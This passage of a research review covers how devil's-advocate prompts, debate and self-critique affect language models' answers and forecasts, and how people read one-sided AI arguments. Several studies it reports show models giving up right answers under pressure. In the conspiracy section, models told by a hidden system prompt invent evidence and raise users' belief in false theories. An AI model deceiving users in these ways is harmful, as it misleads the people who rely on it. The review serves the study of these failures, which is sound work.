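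Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, measured both the correction of wrong answers and the overturning of right ones. They put 327 questions on mathematics, science, code and general reasoning to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. A range of models, including current commercial systems and the answering model itself, then challenged each answer. The instructions told challengers to dispute the reasoning even where it appeared correct, and to give their own answer. The answering model had to judge the challenge before giving its final answer.

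When the first answer was right and the challenger's was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25.1%. When the first answer was wrong and the challenger's was right, they ended on the right answer 84.1% and 93.2% of the time. Abbasloo and Cheng call this close to unconditional surrender. That description fits Gemma, which gave up most of its right answers as well as its wrong ones. It fits Qwen less well, because Qwen corrected 84% of its wrong answers but gave up 47% of its right ones, which shows some ability to tell good challenges from bad. However, three frontier models read 121 cases in which a model had given up a right answer and found no real attempt to argue back in any of them.

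The accounting used for the hospital critics applies here too, except that repairing a wrong answer now takes two steps. The challenge must name the right answer, which happens with chance $r$, and the model must accept it, which happens at the yield rate $y$. With first-answer accuracy $a$ and hold rate $h$, and if every challenge proposes a different answer, accuracy afterwards is

$$a \cdot h + (1-a) \cdot r \cdot y.$$

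Take a model that is right 80% of the time, with $r = 0.5$ and Qwen's two rates. Its accuracy becomes $0.8 \times 0.533 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.841$, or about 0.51. The challenges correct 8 of every 100 answers and spoil 37. To break even, the model would need a hold rate of

$$h = 1 - \frac{(1-a)\,r\,y}{a} \approx 0.895.$$

None of the seven models in *Who Flips?* had a hold rate high enough to avoid losing accuracy under the same assumptions. Qwen3.5-35B had the highest, at 82.5%, but its accuracy would fall from 80% to 76% even if it accepted every correct challenge.

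These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the hold and yield rates come from a probe built to provoke disagreement, and a model that is right 80% of the time may also be more confident in its answers. The loss on the probe itself was smaller, with Qwen3-8B's accuracy falling from 68.2% to 63.5%. This was partly because challengers often ended up agreeing with a right answer despite their instructions, and Qwen then nearly always kept it. A prompt that forces the model to defend a different answer removes this protection.

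The result also depended on the challenger. Qwen's accuracy rose to 77.1% after challenges from GPT-5.6 Sol but fell to 50.6% after challenges from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only 5 of 16 challengers raised its accuracy. Qwen's own counterarguments, the kind a devil's-advocate prompt normally produces, lowered its accuracy to 60.5%. In a separate run with repeated rounds, Gemma's accuracy fell from 32% after one round of arguing against itself to 21% after three, while Qwen's stayed between 60% and 63%.

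The value of $r$ is probably lower when a model argues with itself, because it may still lack the knowledge it needed to answer correctly the first time. Across all challengers, about half the challenges to Qwen's wrong answers contained the right answer. When Abbasloo and Cheng had a model argue against its own answers during training, only 38% did. The diagnostic critics described earlier had the same problem, because they had to find the right diagnosis as well as object to the wrong one.

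### The weight of being contradicted

Models also change their minds when the challenge contains no argument. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it which option another model had picked and how accurate that model was. The adviser didn't exist, but its stated accuracy made it possible to calculate how far Gemma's confidence should move. If the model has confidence $c$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $q$ picks the other one, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

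$$c' = \frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q) + (1-c)q}.$$

If a model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. A drop 2.58 times as large would take the model in this example to 37%, and it would switch answers.

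By the same rule, a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. But with a 50%-accurate adviser, Gemma switched more often than not when its confidence was below 77%. That threshold was 92% with a 60%-accurate adviser and 96% with a 70%-accurate one.

In those trials, the researchers had hidden Gemma's first answer from it. With opposing advice, Gemma switched answers in 85.0% of trials when it couldn't see its first answer, but in only 39.2% when it could. Seeing the answer without any advice left its confidence 21 points too high, while opposing advice with the answer hidden left it 30 points too low. With both together, as in an ordinary conversation, the errors partly canceled and confidence was about 9 points too high. Calibration after a devil's-advocate prompt can therefore look decent because two large errors offset each other, and a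 small change in the format could expose either one. The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice. All of these models are now old, and the task was very simple.

The wording of a challenge can also matter more than its reasoning. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model was challenged with an answer from another model that had not been told to defend a wrong option. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and whenever it was wrong, the challenge was right. The table gives averages over the eight models, and the small mismatches in the last column are due to rounding.

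| How the other answer arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal: answer only, neutral wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 points |
| Rebuttal: "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |
| Rebuttal: half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Rebuttal: full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Rebuttal: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
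| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |

A flat assertion made the models switch much more often than a page of reasoning did, both from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones. The wording had much less effect on the difference between these two rates, which reflects how well the models tell good challenges from bad, though more reasoning improved it somewhat. In a sample that Gemini 2.5 Flash graded for quality, models also tended to switch when the rebuttal was better argued than their own answer.

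For the side-by-side comparison, Kim and Khashabi put the question and both answers into a single prompt and asked which was more accurate. This gave the best result, but almost all of its advantage over the full rebuttal comes from two models. The difference between the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers given up rose from 11 to 26 points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 22 to 36 for Llama 4 Scout. For the other six models it changed by less than 4 points, and in some cases it fell. GPT-4.1 gave up fewer right answers in the comparison (13.4% instead of 23.5%) but also corrected fewer wrong ones (39.7% instead of 49.0%), so the main change was that it switched answers less often. GPT-4o mini switched more often.

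Caution about changing an answer is useful when the first answer is usually right. At the average rates in the table, and if every challenge to a wrong answer names the right one, a model that starts at 80% accuracy would end at 57% after full rebuttals and at 66% after side-by-side comparisons. The real losses would probably be smaller, because these rates come only from questions on which two models disagreed, and such questions tend to be hard. Since the comparison lowers accuracy less, a user who wants a model to weigh a steelman against its plain answer would do better to put both into a new conversation as two candidate answers. Running the comparison in both orders is also worthwhile, because order mattered a lot when Li and colleagues had a model justify every answer.

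### Training a model to rule on its own counterargument

Telling a model to stand its ground has little effect. Abbasloo and Cheng tried three instructions of increasing strength, the strongest of which told the model to keep its first answer unless the opposition proved it wrong "beyond doubt". Qwen's hold rate rose from 53.4% to 59.5%, and Gemma's from 24.8% to 30.9%. Asking the model to rule explicitly on the challenge before giving its final answer helped a bit more. Without this step, both models' final accuracy dropped by roughly 5 points.

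They then tried to train the skill directly, with a method they call Self-Disagreement. In each training step, a single model does the following.

1. It answers a question. This answer is the thesis.
2. In a separate context, it sees the question and the thesis and writes the strongest case it can against the thesis. This is the antithesis. The model doesn't see the correct answer, so it can't save its objections for wrong theses.
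3. It returns to the first conversation, rules on whether the antithesis has the right answer, and gives a final answer, the synthesis.

A program compares the answers with the correct one. Apart from penalties for unreadable output, the reward is

$$R = \beta\, c_S + 0.4\, c_v + c_T - 0.5\,(\text{surrender} + \text{stubbornness}).$$

Here $c_S$, $c_v$ and $c_T$ are 1 if the synthesis, the ruling and the thesis, respectively, are right, and 0 otherwise. "Surrender" is 1 if the model abandons a right thesis, and "stubbornness" is 1 if the thesis was wrong, the antithesis was right and the model still ends up wrong. The factor $\beta$ is normally 1, but it is 2 when the thesis and antithesis are both wrong, because the model then has to find a new answer.

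Because the penalties are equal, judging the antithesis correctly raises the reward by 1.9 points whether the thesis is right or wrong. A model with a right thesis receives 2.4 points if it rejects a wrong antithesis and 0.5 if it accepts it. A model with a wrong thesis receives 1.4 points if it accepts a right antithesis and −0.5 if it rejects it. The model receives no reward for writing the antithesis, so it has no incentive to write weak objections.

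The next table shows the rates before and after training. The last two columns come from the accounting formula with $r = 0.5$. "Break-even" is the first-answer accuracy above which challenges do more harm than good.

| Model | Hold rate | Yield rate | Accuracy after challenge, starting from 80% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 76% | 71% |
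| Gemma-2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 29% | 38% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 77% | 73% |

The trained models gave up far fewer right answers, but they also rejected nearly half of the correct challenges to wrong ones. To test whether training had only made the models switch less often, Abbasloo and Cheng artificially lowered the untrained models' switching rate to match that of the trained ones, using identical first answers and challenges. The untrained models' final accuracy was still 4 to 12 points lower, so the trained models had become better at choosing when to switch. By the researchers' estimate, however, the trained models achieved only about a third of the improvement that perfect decisions would bring.

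Other methods did not produce this skill. Training on the same questions with a reward only for the right answer improved first answers but slightly lowered the hold rates, to 50.0% for Qwen and 21.1% for Gemma. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself on a second attempt, reached 49.1% and 28.9%. When asked to review its final answer once more, the untrained Qwen kept the same answer 95% of the time. Training against a fixed objection that named no error gave Qwen a little under half of the full method's gain. So the model learned partly to resist pressure in general, and the rest of the gain depended on objections with real content.

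Abbasloo and Cheng also ran the whole exchange on nine public tests. Accuracy after the models' own counterarguments rose with training from 50.0% to 55.9% for Qwen and from 19.9% to 37.8% for Gemma. Comparing accuracy after the counterarguments with that of the first answers is more useful for deciding whether to use a devil's-advocate prompt.

| Model | First answer | After arguing against itself |
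|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after | 36.9% | 37.8% |

The untrained models got worse when they argued against themselves. The trained models gained less than a point from it, so the training mostly removed the harm, and a user who only wants the right answer could skip the self-criticism with almost no loss. The training is useful mainly in conversations where someone else disagrees with the model.

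These experiments cover small models and questions with checkable answers. Larger models may need less help, since Qwen3 14B, before any training, gave up a right answer in only 1.8% of all cases when it argued against itself. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on questions without a reference answer, which include many of the policy and value disputes that people ask to have steelmanned.

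### Assigned dissent or a simple vote

A user can have several models discuss a question and tell one of them to disagree, instead of asking one model to argue with itself. Asking each model separately and taking the majority answer requires less computation, so assigned dissent is worth using only if it improves on that vote.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) examines how much assigned dissent changes models' positions. Pairs of recent models from different developers discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. At selected points, Qian privately instructed one model to oppose the message it was answering. The share of replies in which the other model reported leaning toward disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But the other model changed its chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the normal discussions. That is a difference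 of about four cases in 300, so a vote in a committee like this would come out almost the same with or without the devil's advocate. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, did endorse its earlier reasoning less strongly after the argument, at 5.54 instead of 6.26 on a seven-point scale.

This looks very different from the flip rates of up to 97% in *Who Flips?*. Qian's study used newer models that reasoned before answering. It also asked opinion questions, which have no right answers, so the models had no error to discover and the study can't show whether they were right to hold firm. Nemeth argues that devil's advocates are weak because people don't engage with someone who is only pretending, but that doesn't apply here because the other model wasn't told that the dissent was assigned.

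*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses questions that do have right answers, and compares the majority of three models' first answers with their majority after a debate. Debate improved little on the first vote, and more often left all three models agreeing on the same wrong answer. Voting works because independent voters make different mistakes. If three voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$, or about 90%, of cases. If they always agree, it is right in only 80%. After twelve rounds of debate, the study's three models were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of separate reflection. A user who sees three models agree after a debate should therefore be hardly more confident than after seeing one model's answer.

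Results on accuracy vary with the task. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o that debated for five rounds identified product attributes correctly 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote over ten separate answers, which used the same number of model calls. On legal contracts, *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) reports 80.6% accuracy for the best debate between three copies of GPT-5-mini and 83.4% for a single copy. These debates did not assign anyone to dissent, so they are only indirect evidence about devil's advocates.

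Dissent can help most when the majority is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the majority of three debating models was right 74.3% of the time. A perfect method for spotting when the minority was right would have raised this to 84.3%, so better use of dissent could add at most 10 points. A method that sided with the minority too often would overturn some of the majority's correct answers. Weaker models are also poor at recognizing when the majority is wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but when the majority was wrong, the weaker ones sometimes deferred to it without engaging with the evidence.

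An assigned dissenter disagrees whether or not the majority is right, so its dissent is not evidence of an error. Disagreement between models that answered separately is some evidence, since they tend to disagree more on questions they get wrong. It would therefore make sense to collect separate answers first and request counterarguments only where those answers conflict. First-answer accuracy is likely to be lower on those questions, and under the accounting formula, that is when a challenge is most likely to help. The models should then compare the competing answers side by side, without labels identifying their own. None of these studies tested that combination.

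## Effects of the prompts on probability forecasts

Forecasting is a cleaner test than most of the questions so far, which had answers that someone already knew. Nobody knows whether the bank will cut its rate until it meets. The model's answer is itself a probability, so there is no separate answer for a counterargument to overturn, and the Brier score compares that probability directly with the outcome. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives three reasons to use questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events: the outcome doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, the model can't have memorized it, and a forecaster can't expect to gain by misstating a probability.

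The second reason holds only for events that occur after the model's training data ends. Researchers who don't want to wait for outcomes test older models on past events that meet this condition, so most of the results below come from models that newer ones have replaced.

### Thirty-eight ways to ask

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 100 yes-or-no questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and included whether Ukraine would regain Crimea and whether a US interest rate would rise. A control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. Another 37 prompts added to or changed the control, and several instructed the model to consider both sides. In the table, a negative difference means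 better forecasts than with the control.

| Prompt | Key wording | Brier difference | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Pros and cons | "generate a list of pros and cons" | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | "What chain of events and factors led to this outcome?" | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Self-critique | "review your response to identify any potential errors or omissions" | −0.004 | 16.5 |
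| Simulated debate | "Simulate a 3 turn debate between two sides who disagree" | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Simulated dialogue | "Alex believes the answer is yes, while Morgan argues for no" | +0.009 | 13.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | "Generate 5 candidate answers to the question, providing reasoning for each" | +0.033 | 17.5 |

The premortem had the model imagine that a year had passed and explain first why the event had happened, then why it had not.

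In the main analysis, which allowed for differences among questions and models, only "propose, evaluate, select" had a statistically significant effect, and it made forecasts worse. The researchers seem to have corrected the results in the main table twice for the number of prompts, but the other five prompts' effects would not be significant even without a correction. In a simpler analysis, the improvements from the pros-and-cons and premortem prompts were significant only before correction.

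The study doesn't rule out a small benefit. The 95% interval for the pros-and-cons prompt, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.020 to +0.002. For comparison, a forecaster who states every probability 10 points too high loses 0.01.

Any such benefit may come from writing before answering rather than from considering opposing arguments. The control prompt asked for a number straight away, while the pros-and-cons prompt made the model write something first. Telling the model to reason step by step, with no mention of two sides, improved the score by 0.011, and just having it repeat the question first improved the score by 0.006.

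The pros-and-cons and premortem prompts also moved forecasts further from 50%, whereas a prompt that reduces overconfidence should move them closer. This would be a problem only if the forecasts made without these prompts were already too extreme. If a set of forecasts $f$ is well calibrated, its expected Brier score is the average of $f(1-f)$, which can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The actual score for each prompt can be estimated from the models' average scores and the differences between prompts.

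| Prompt | Expected Brier score if calibrated | Estimated actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.214 | 0.22 |
| Pros and cons | 0.211 | 0.21 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 0.199 | 0.25 |

With 100 questions, chance could easily explain the small gaps in the first two rows, so the plain forecasts had little overconfidence to correct. "Propose, evaluate, select" created overconfidence by making forecasts more extreme and less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models have trouble proposing and evaluating answers at the same time. The final step, in which the model picks the most promising candidate, may also contribute. The methods that improved calibration on factual questions instead kept every candidate and divided the probability among them.

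None of the 37 prompts assigned the model a single side to argue. The results are evidence about two-sided prompts and do not show how steelmanning one outcome affects a forecast.

A second study tested longer prompts on the same questions and added OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A seven-step "yes versus no" prompt asked the model for reasons why the answer might be no, reasons why it might be yes, and a rating of each reason's strength. The model then gave a probability, checked it for over- or underconfidence, and gave a final one. This prompt made the Brier score 0.004 worse in the main analysis and 0.004 better in the simpler one, and neither change was significant. A shorter "scratchpad" prompt, which also asked for reasons on both sides, made the score 0.003 worse. A prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, the premortem and other techniques from research on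 people improved it by 0.009, again not significantly. The researchers had chosen the parts of that prompt because they did well on these same 100 questions, which should have favored it, so the lack of a clear gain is stronger evidence against a benefit. They report that the effects were largely the same with the reasoning models but don't give o1's result for each prompt.

The scratchpad prompt came from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). On the paper's 914 questions, reasoning in a scratchpad changed GPT-4's Brier score from 0.208 to 0.209, improved Gemini Pro's from 0.243 to 0.230 and worsened the small Llama 2 13B's from 0.226 to 0.268. News articles, which supply recent information that a prompt can't draw out of the model, helped much more. The paper's forecasting system, run on GPT-4 without special training, scored 0.206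 without news and 0.186 with it.

Halawi and colleagues also found that most of their full system's calibration error came from underconfidence. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, which they attribute to safety training that makes models hedge. A devil's-advocate prompt that pulled such a system's forecasts toward 50% would make them worse.

### When asking for reasons raises every probability

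A prompt can change a model's Brier score by making it say "likely" more often, whatever the question. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues encountered this problem with PaLM 2, an old Google model, in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024). They used 78 events from a prediction market among Google employees. Judging by the scores, only about a quarter of the events happened.

The "both sides" strategy resembles steelmanning both outcomes. The model was prompted separately for all the evidence that the event would happen and all the evidence that it would not, and it then read both texts and made a forecast. The "crowd" strategy averaged forecasts from several expert personas, each of which explained its reasoning.

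| Forecaster | Brier | Brier on events that happened | Brier on events that did not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| Told to act as an expert forecaster | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| Both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.216 |
| Crowd | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
| Prediction market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |

The basic prompt scored better than every elaborate strategy and even the market. Pratt and colleagues suspected this was because it produced low probabilities, which score well when most events don't happen. Asking the model for a rationale before its answer consistently raised its probabilities.

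The researchers also reworded each event as its opposite. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the averages were 25% and 60%, or about 86% in total before rounding. So the model's forecasts leaned toward "no" with both wordings.

Simple algebra shows how much such a lean matters. If a prompt adds $d$ to every forecast, the Brier score changes by

$$d^2 + 2d\,(\bar{f} - \bar{y}),$$

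where $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast before the change and $\bar{y}$ is the share of events that happened. Suppose forecasts average 25% and a prompt raises them all by 10 points. If 25% of the events happen, the score gets worse by 0.01. If 40% happen, it improves by 0.02. The same prompt can look harmful on one set of questions and helpful on another, though it has told the model nothing about any of them.

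The crowd strategy did much better than the basic prompt on events that happened and much worse on events that did not, which fits a general rise in probabilities well. The both-sides strategy fits less well, because it did worse on events that didn't happen and no better on those that did. Higher probabilities alone would have improved its score on the events that happened, so the strategy seems to have made the forecasts less informative too.

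The two arguments may not have caused all of that damage. The last step of the both-sides strategy also told the model to act as an expert forecaster, and this instruction alone raised the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.148. Adding the arguments raised it only to 0.155. On a second set of events, the arguments raised the score more than the instruction did. It was 0.106 with the basic prompt, 0.121 with the expert instruction and 0.144 with both sides.

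To correct for the lean toward "no", Pratt and colleagues averaged the scores for the two kinds of event, as in the table's last column. This removes the advantage of low probabilities, but forecasters no longer get the best average by reporting what they believe. If 25% of events happen and a forecaster knows nothing more, saying 25% every time gives an average of 0.3125, while saying 50% every time gives a better average of 0.25.

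The lean had little effect on the results of Schoenegger and colleagues. Forecasts averaged 45.3% with the control, 44.8% with pros and cons and 46.9% with the premortem. But written reasoning can make a model's forecasts inconsistent. In an experiment in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), removing the reasoning from the prompts cut the squared mismatch between forecasts for an event and its opposite by 85%, from 0.047 to 0.007. Accuracy, measured by the Brier score, improved by less than 3%.

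### Better calibrated or better informed

A low Brier score doesn't by itself show how much a model knows about individual questions, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out. Someone who says 5% every time scores well if 95% of events don't happen. The split that Koriat and colleagues used for people's answers solves this problem for forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

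Here uncertainty depends only on how many of the events happen, reliability is the squared calibration error (lower is better), and resolution again measures discrimination (higher is better).

Suppose a model forecasts 100 events, of which 25 happen. It gives 60 of them a 10% chance, and 9 of those happen. It gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and 16 of those happen. The uncertainty term is 0.1875 in every row below.

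| Change to the forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0055 | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| All 10 points higher | 0.0175 | 0.015 | 0.190 |
| 10% becomes 15%, and 50% becomes 40% | 0 | 0.015 | 0.1725 |
| The 40 doubtful events split into 20 at 70% (12 happen) and 20 at 30% (4 happen) | 0.0055 | 0.031 | 0.162 |

Moving whole groups of forecasts up or down changes reliability but not resolution, even when it produces perfect calibration. Only the split in the last row required information about particular events. A steelman that brings out neglected evidence should therefore raise resolution. If a prompt improves only reliability, a simple correction to the model's numbers could achieve the same improvement. Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Pratt and colleagues report reliability and resolution separately.

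Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested several ways of organizing copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The copies could see the market's earlier prices but couldn't search the web. In the debate version, three copies read one another's forecasts and revised their own. In the consensus version, they repeated this until their forecasts nearly agreed or they ran out of rounds.

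| Arrangement | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three separate forecasts | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Debate | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The researchers had predicted that debate would improve calibration while reducing resolution. Resolution was lower than for separate forecasts, but calibration was no better. The market price scored 0.152, better than all three arrangements.

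None of these differences between arrangements was statistically significant, and about half of the gap between debate and separate forecasts comes from a single question about the price of oil. The market probability was 59% and the separate forecasts averaged 58%, but the debaters lowered their forecast to 12% during the debate, and the event happened. The researchers estimate that confirming a gap of this size would take roughly 2,000 questions. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of an assigned side, because the debaters were free to agree from the start.

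### Critical thinking, contrarian prompts and newer models

An instruction to question one's first view is milder than a devil's-advocate prompt, and it doesn't seem to be enough. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, checked whether a model's first estimate predicts how it will change its mind. For someone who reasons consistently it shouldn't, just as the choice of an assigned side shouldn't move estimates in a predictable direction. They fitted the line

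$$\text{change in estimate} = \beta_0 + M \times \text{first estimate}.$$

If $M$ is 0.1, the gap between an estimate that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% will grow on average by 6 points, from 60 to 66. The researchers found positive values of $M$ across models and subjects, even with a prompt that encouraged the model to challenge its prior beliefs. Forecasting was among the subjects most prone to this, and higher values of $M$ went with worse Brier scores. However, a separate model inferred the estimates from the text of the reasoning, so some of the pattern may reflect increasingly confident wording.

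No published study appears to have isolated the effect of an opposing-case prompt on the forecasts of a 2026 model. Published tests on these models examine other features of the prompt. For example, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared asking for a match score first with asking for probabilities first. The average Brier scores differed by 0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029. A test of a pros-and-cons prompt with an interval that narrow could confirm or rule out a benefit of 0.009.

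The closest recent work is *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), which examines whether such prompts make a model more useful to a human forecaster. Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that the two tended to err in the same direction. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced this overlap but did not consistently eliminate it.

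Less overlap can be valuable even if the model's own forecasts don't improve. If a person's and a model's errors average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average forecast is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce the error variance of the combined forecast from $0.8\sigma^2$ to $0.7\sigma^2$. A contrarian prompt could also lower the correlation just by adding random errors to the model's forecasts, which would increase the model's error variance and could cancel the gain. An experimenter would have to score the combined forecasts with and without the prompt to find out whether it improves them.

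## How users read a one-sided case

A steelman can mislead its reader even if writing it doesn't change the model's own forecast. Suppose a reader gives a rate cut a 20% chance and knows that the model picks the right side of such questions 80% of the time. If a text arguing for a cut is the model's own answer, the reader should move to 50%, because the model gives that answer four times as often before a cut as before a decision to hold. If someone told the model to argue for a cut, it would have taken that side whatever the bank was about to do, so the choice of side is no evidence and only the facts in the text should count. A reader who mistakes the steelman for the model's own answer ends up 30 points too high, on top of any change that the facts justify.

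### What the reader knows about the request

Whether readers make this mistake probably depends on what they know about how the text came about. Three situations are common:

- The reader asked for the steelman and knows it.
- The instruction is in a system prompt, which a company or developer writes for the model and the user normally doesn't see.
- Someone else asked for the steelman and pasted the result into an email or a report, and the reader never saw the request.

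No published study appears to measure directly whether readers in any of these situations mistake a one-sided case for a balanced one. Researchers have tested hidden instructions most thoroughly, but mainly to measure how persuasive the resulting text is.

The nearest evidence on readers who know that a one-sided case was requested comes from a study of a robot. People tend to take what someone says as a sign of what that person believes, even when circumstances dictated it, which psychologists call the correspondence bias. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, tested whether this bias extends to machines. They analyzed the answers of 231 US adults who had watched a one-minute speech for or against legal medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate student or a humanoid robot, and the experimenters said that the speaker had either chosen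 the position or been assigned it. Viewers then rated what they thought the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

| Speaker | Origin of the position | Rated belief after speech in favor | Rated belief after speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human | Assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | Chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
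| Robot | Assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

If viewers had fully accounted for the assignment, the gap in those rows would be close to zero. For the robot, the gap hardly shrank, and the overall effect of mentioning an assignment could have been due to chance. Viewers were also more confident about the robot's beliefs than about the human's.

A scripted robot is very different from a chatbot that has just followed the reader's own instruction, and someone who typed "make the strongest case" is less likely to forget it than someone who read a line before a video. Some viewers may also have meant only that the robot's program opposed legalization. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a notice saying "this position was assigned" to be enough. It doesn't contradict Nemeth's finding that role-played dissent fails to open people's minds, because a listener can believe a speaker is sincere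 and remain unmoved.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false, and in three of the four experiments they also used the prompt to allow the model to invent evidence. Participants couldn't see this prompt, though the researchers warned them in the consent form that the information might be inaccurate.

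In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. If a reader's belief in a false claim rises from 55% to 68.6%, their Brier score worsens from 0.30 to 0.47, so the conversations arguing for false theories made readers' calibration substantially worse.

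Participants also rated the model on a scale from −2 (unbiased) to 2 (biased). The average was 0.14 when it argued for the theory and 0.19 when it argued against it, a difference that chance could explain. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether readers mistake advocacy for balance. People rated a model that made up evidence for a false theory as no more biased than one that debunked it, and both averages were near the midpoint. But both models were advocates, and without a group that talked to a balanced model, the ratings can't show how much of the advocacy people noticed. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the model had argued for the theory.

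The experiment in which Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments is more relevant here, because a steelman is supposed to be honest. Belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when the same model was free to invent evidence. In about 15% of the accurate-only conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it could invent evidence. Selected true facts therefore moved readers toward conclusions that were mostly false.

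The effect also depends on whether the model follows the instruction. When models were again allowed to invent claims, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Newer models are not always stricter. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often obeys a system prompt that tells it to lie.

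Nobody appears to have studied how people read model text that someone else has copied. The last of the conspiracy experiments comes closest, because it measured what people would share. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude and Grok had raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people who would post in favor of the theory rose by only about 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Arguing against the theory cut that share by 24 points on average. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. However, these participants wrote their own posts. Pasting the model's text takes less effort and gives the next reader the whole case, without showing that someone asked the model to argue one side.

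A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could show the same steelman to people who had asked for it, people who had seen someone else ask for it, and people who had seen no request, then have them all guess what probability the model would give if asked plainly. They could then compare those guesses with the model's actual answer. Another group should read a balanced answer to provide a baseline for the ratings of bias.

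### How far people follow the model

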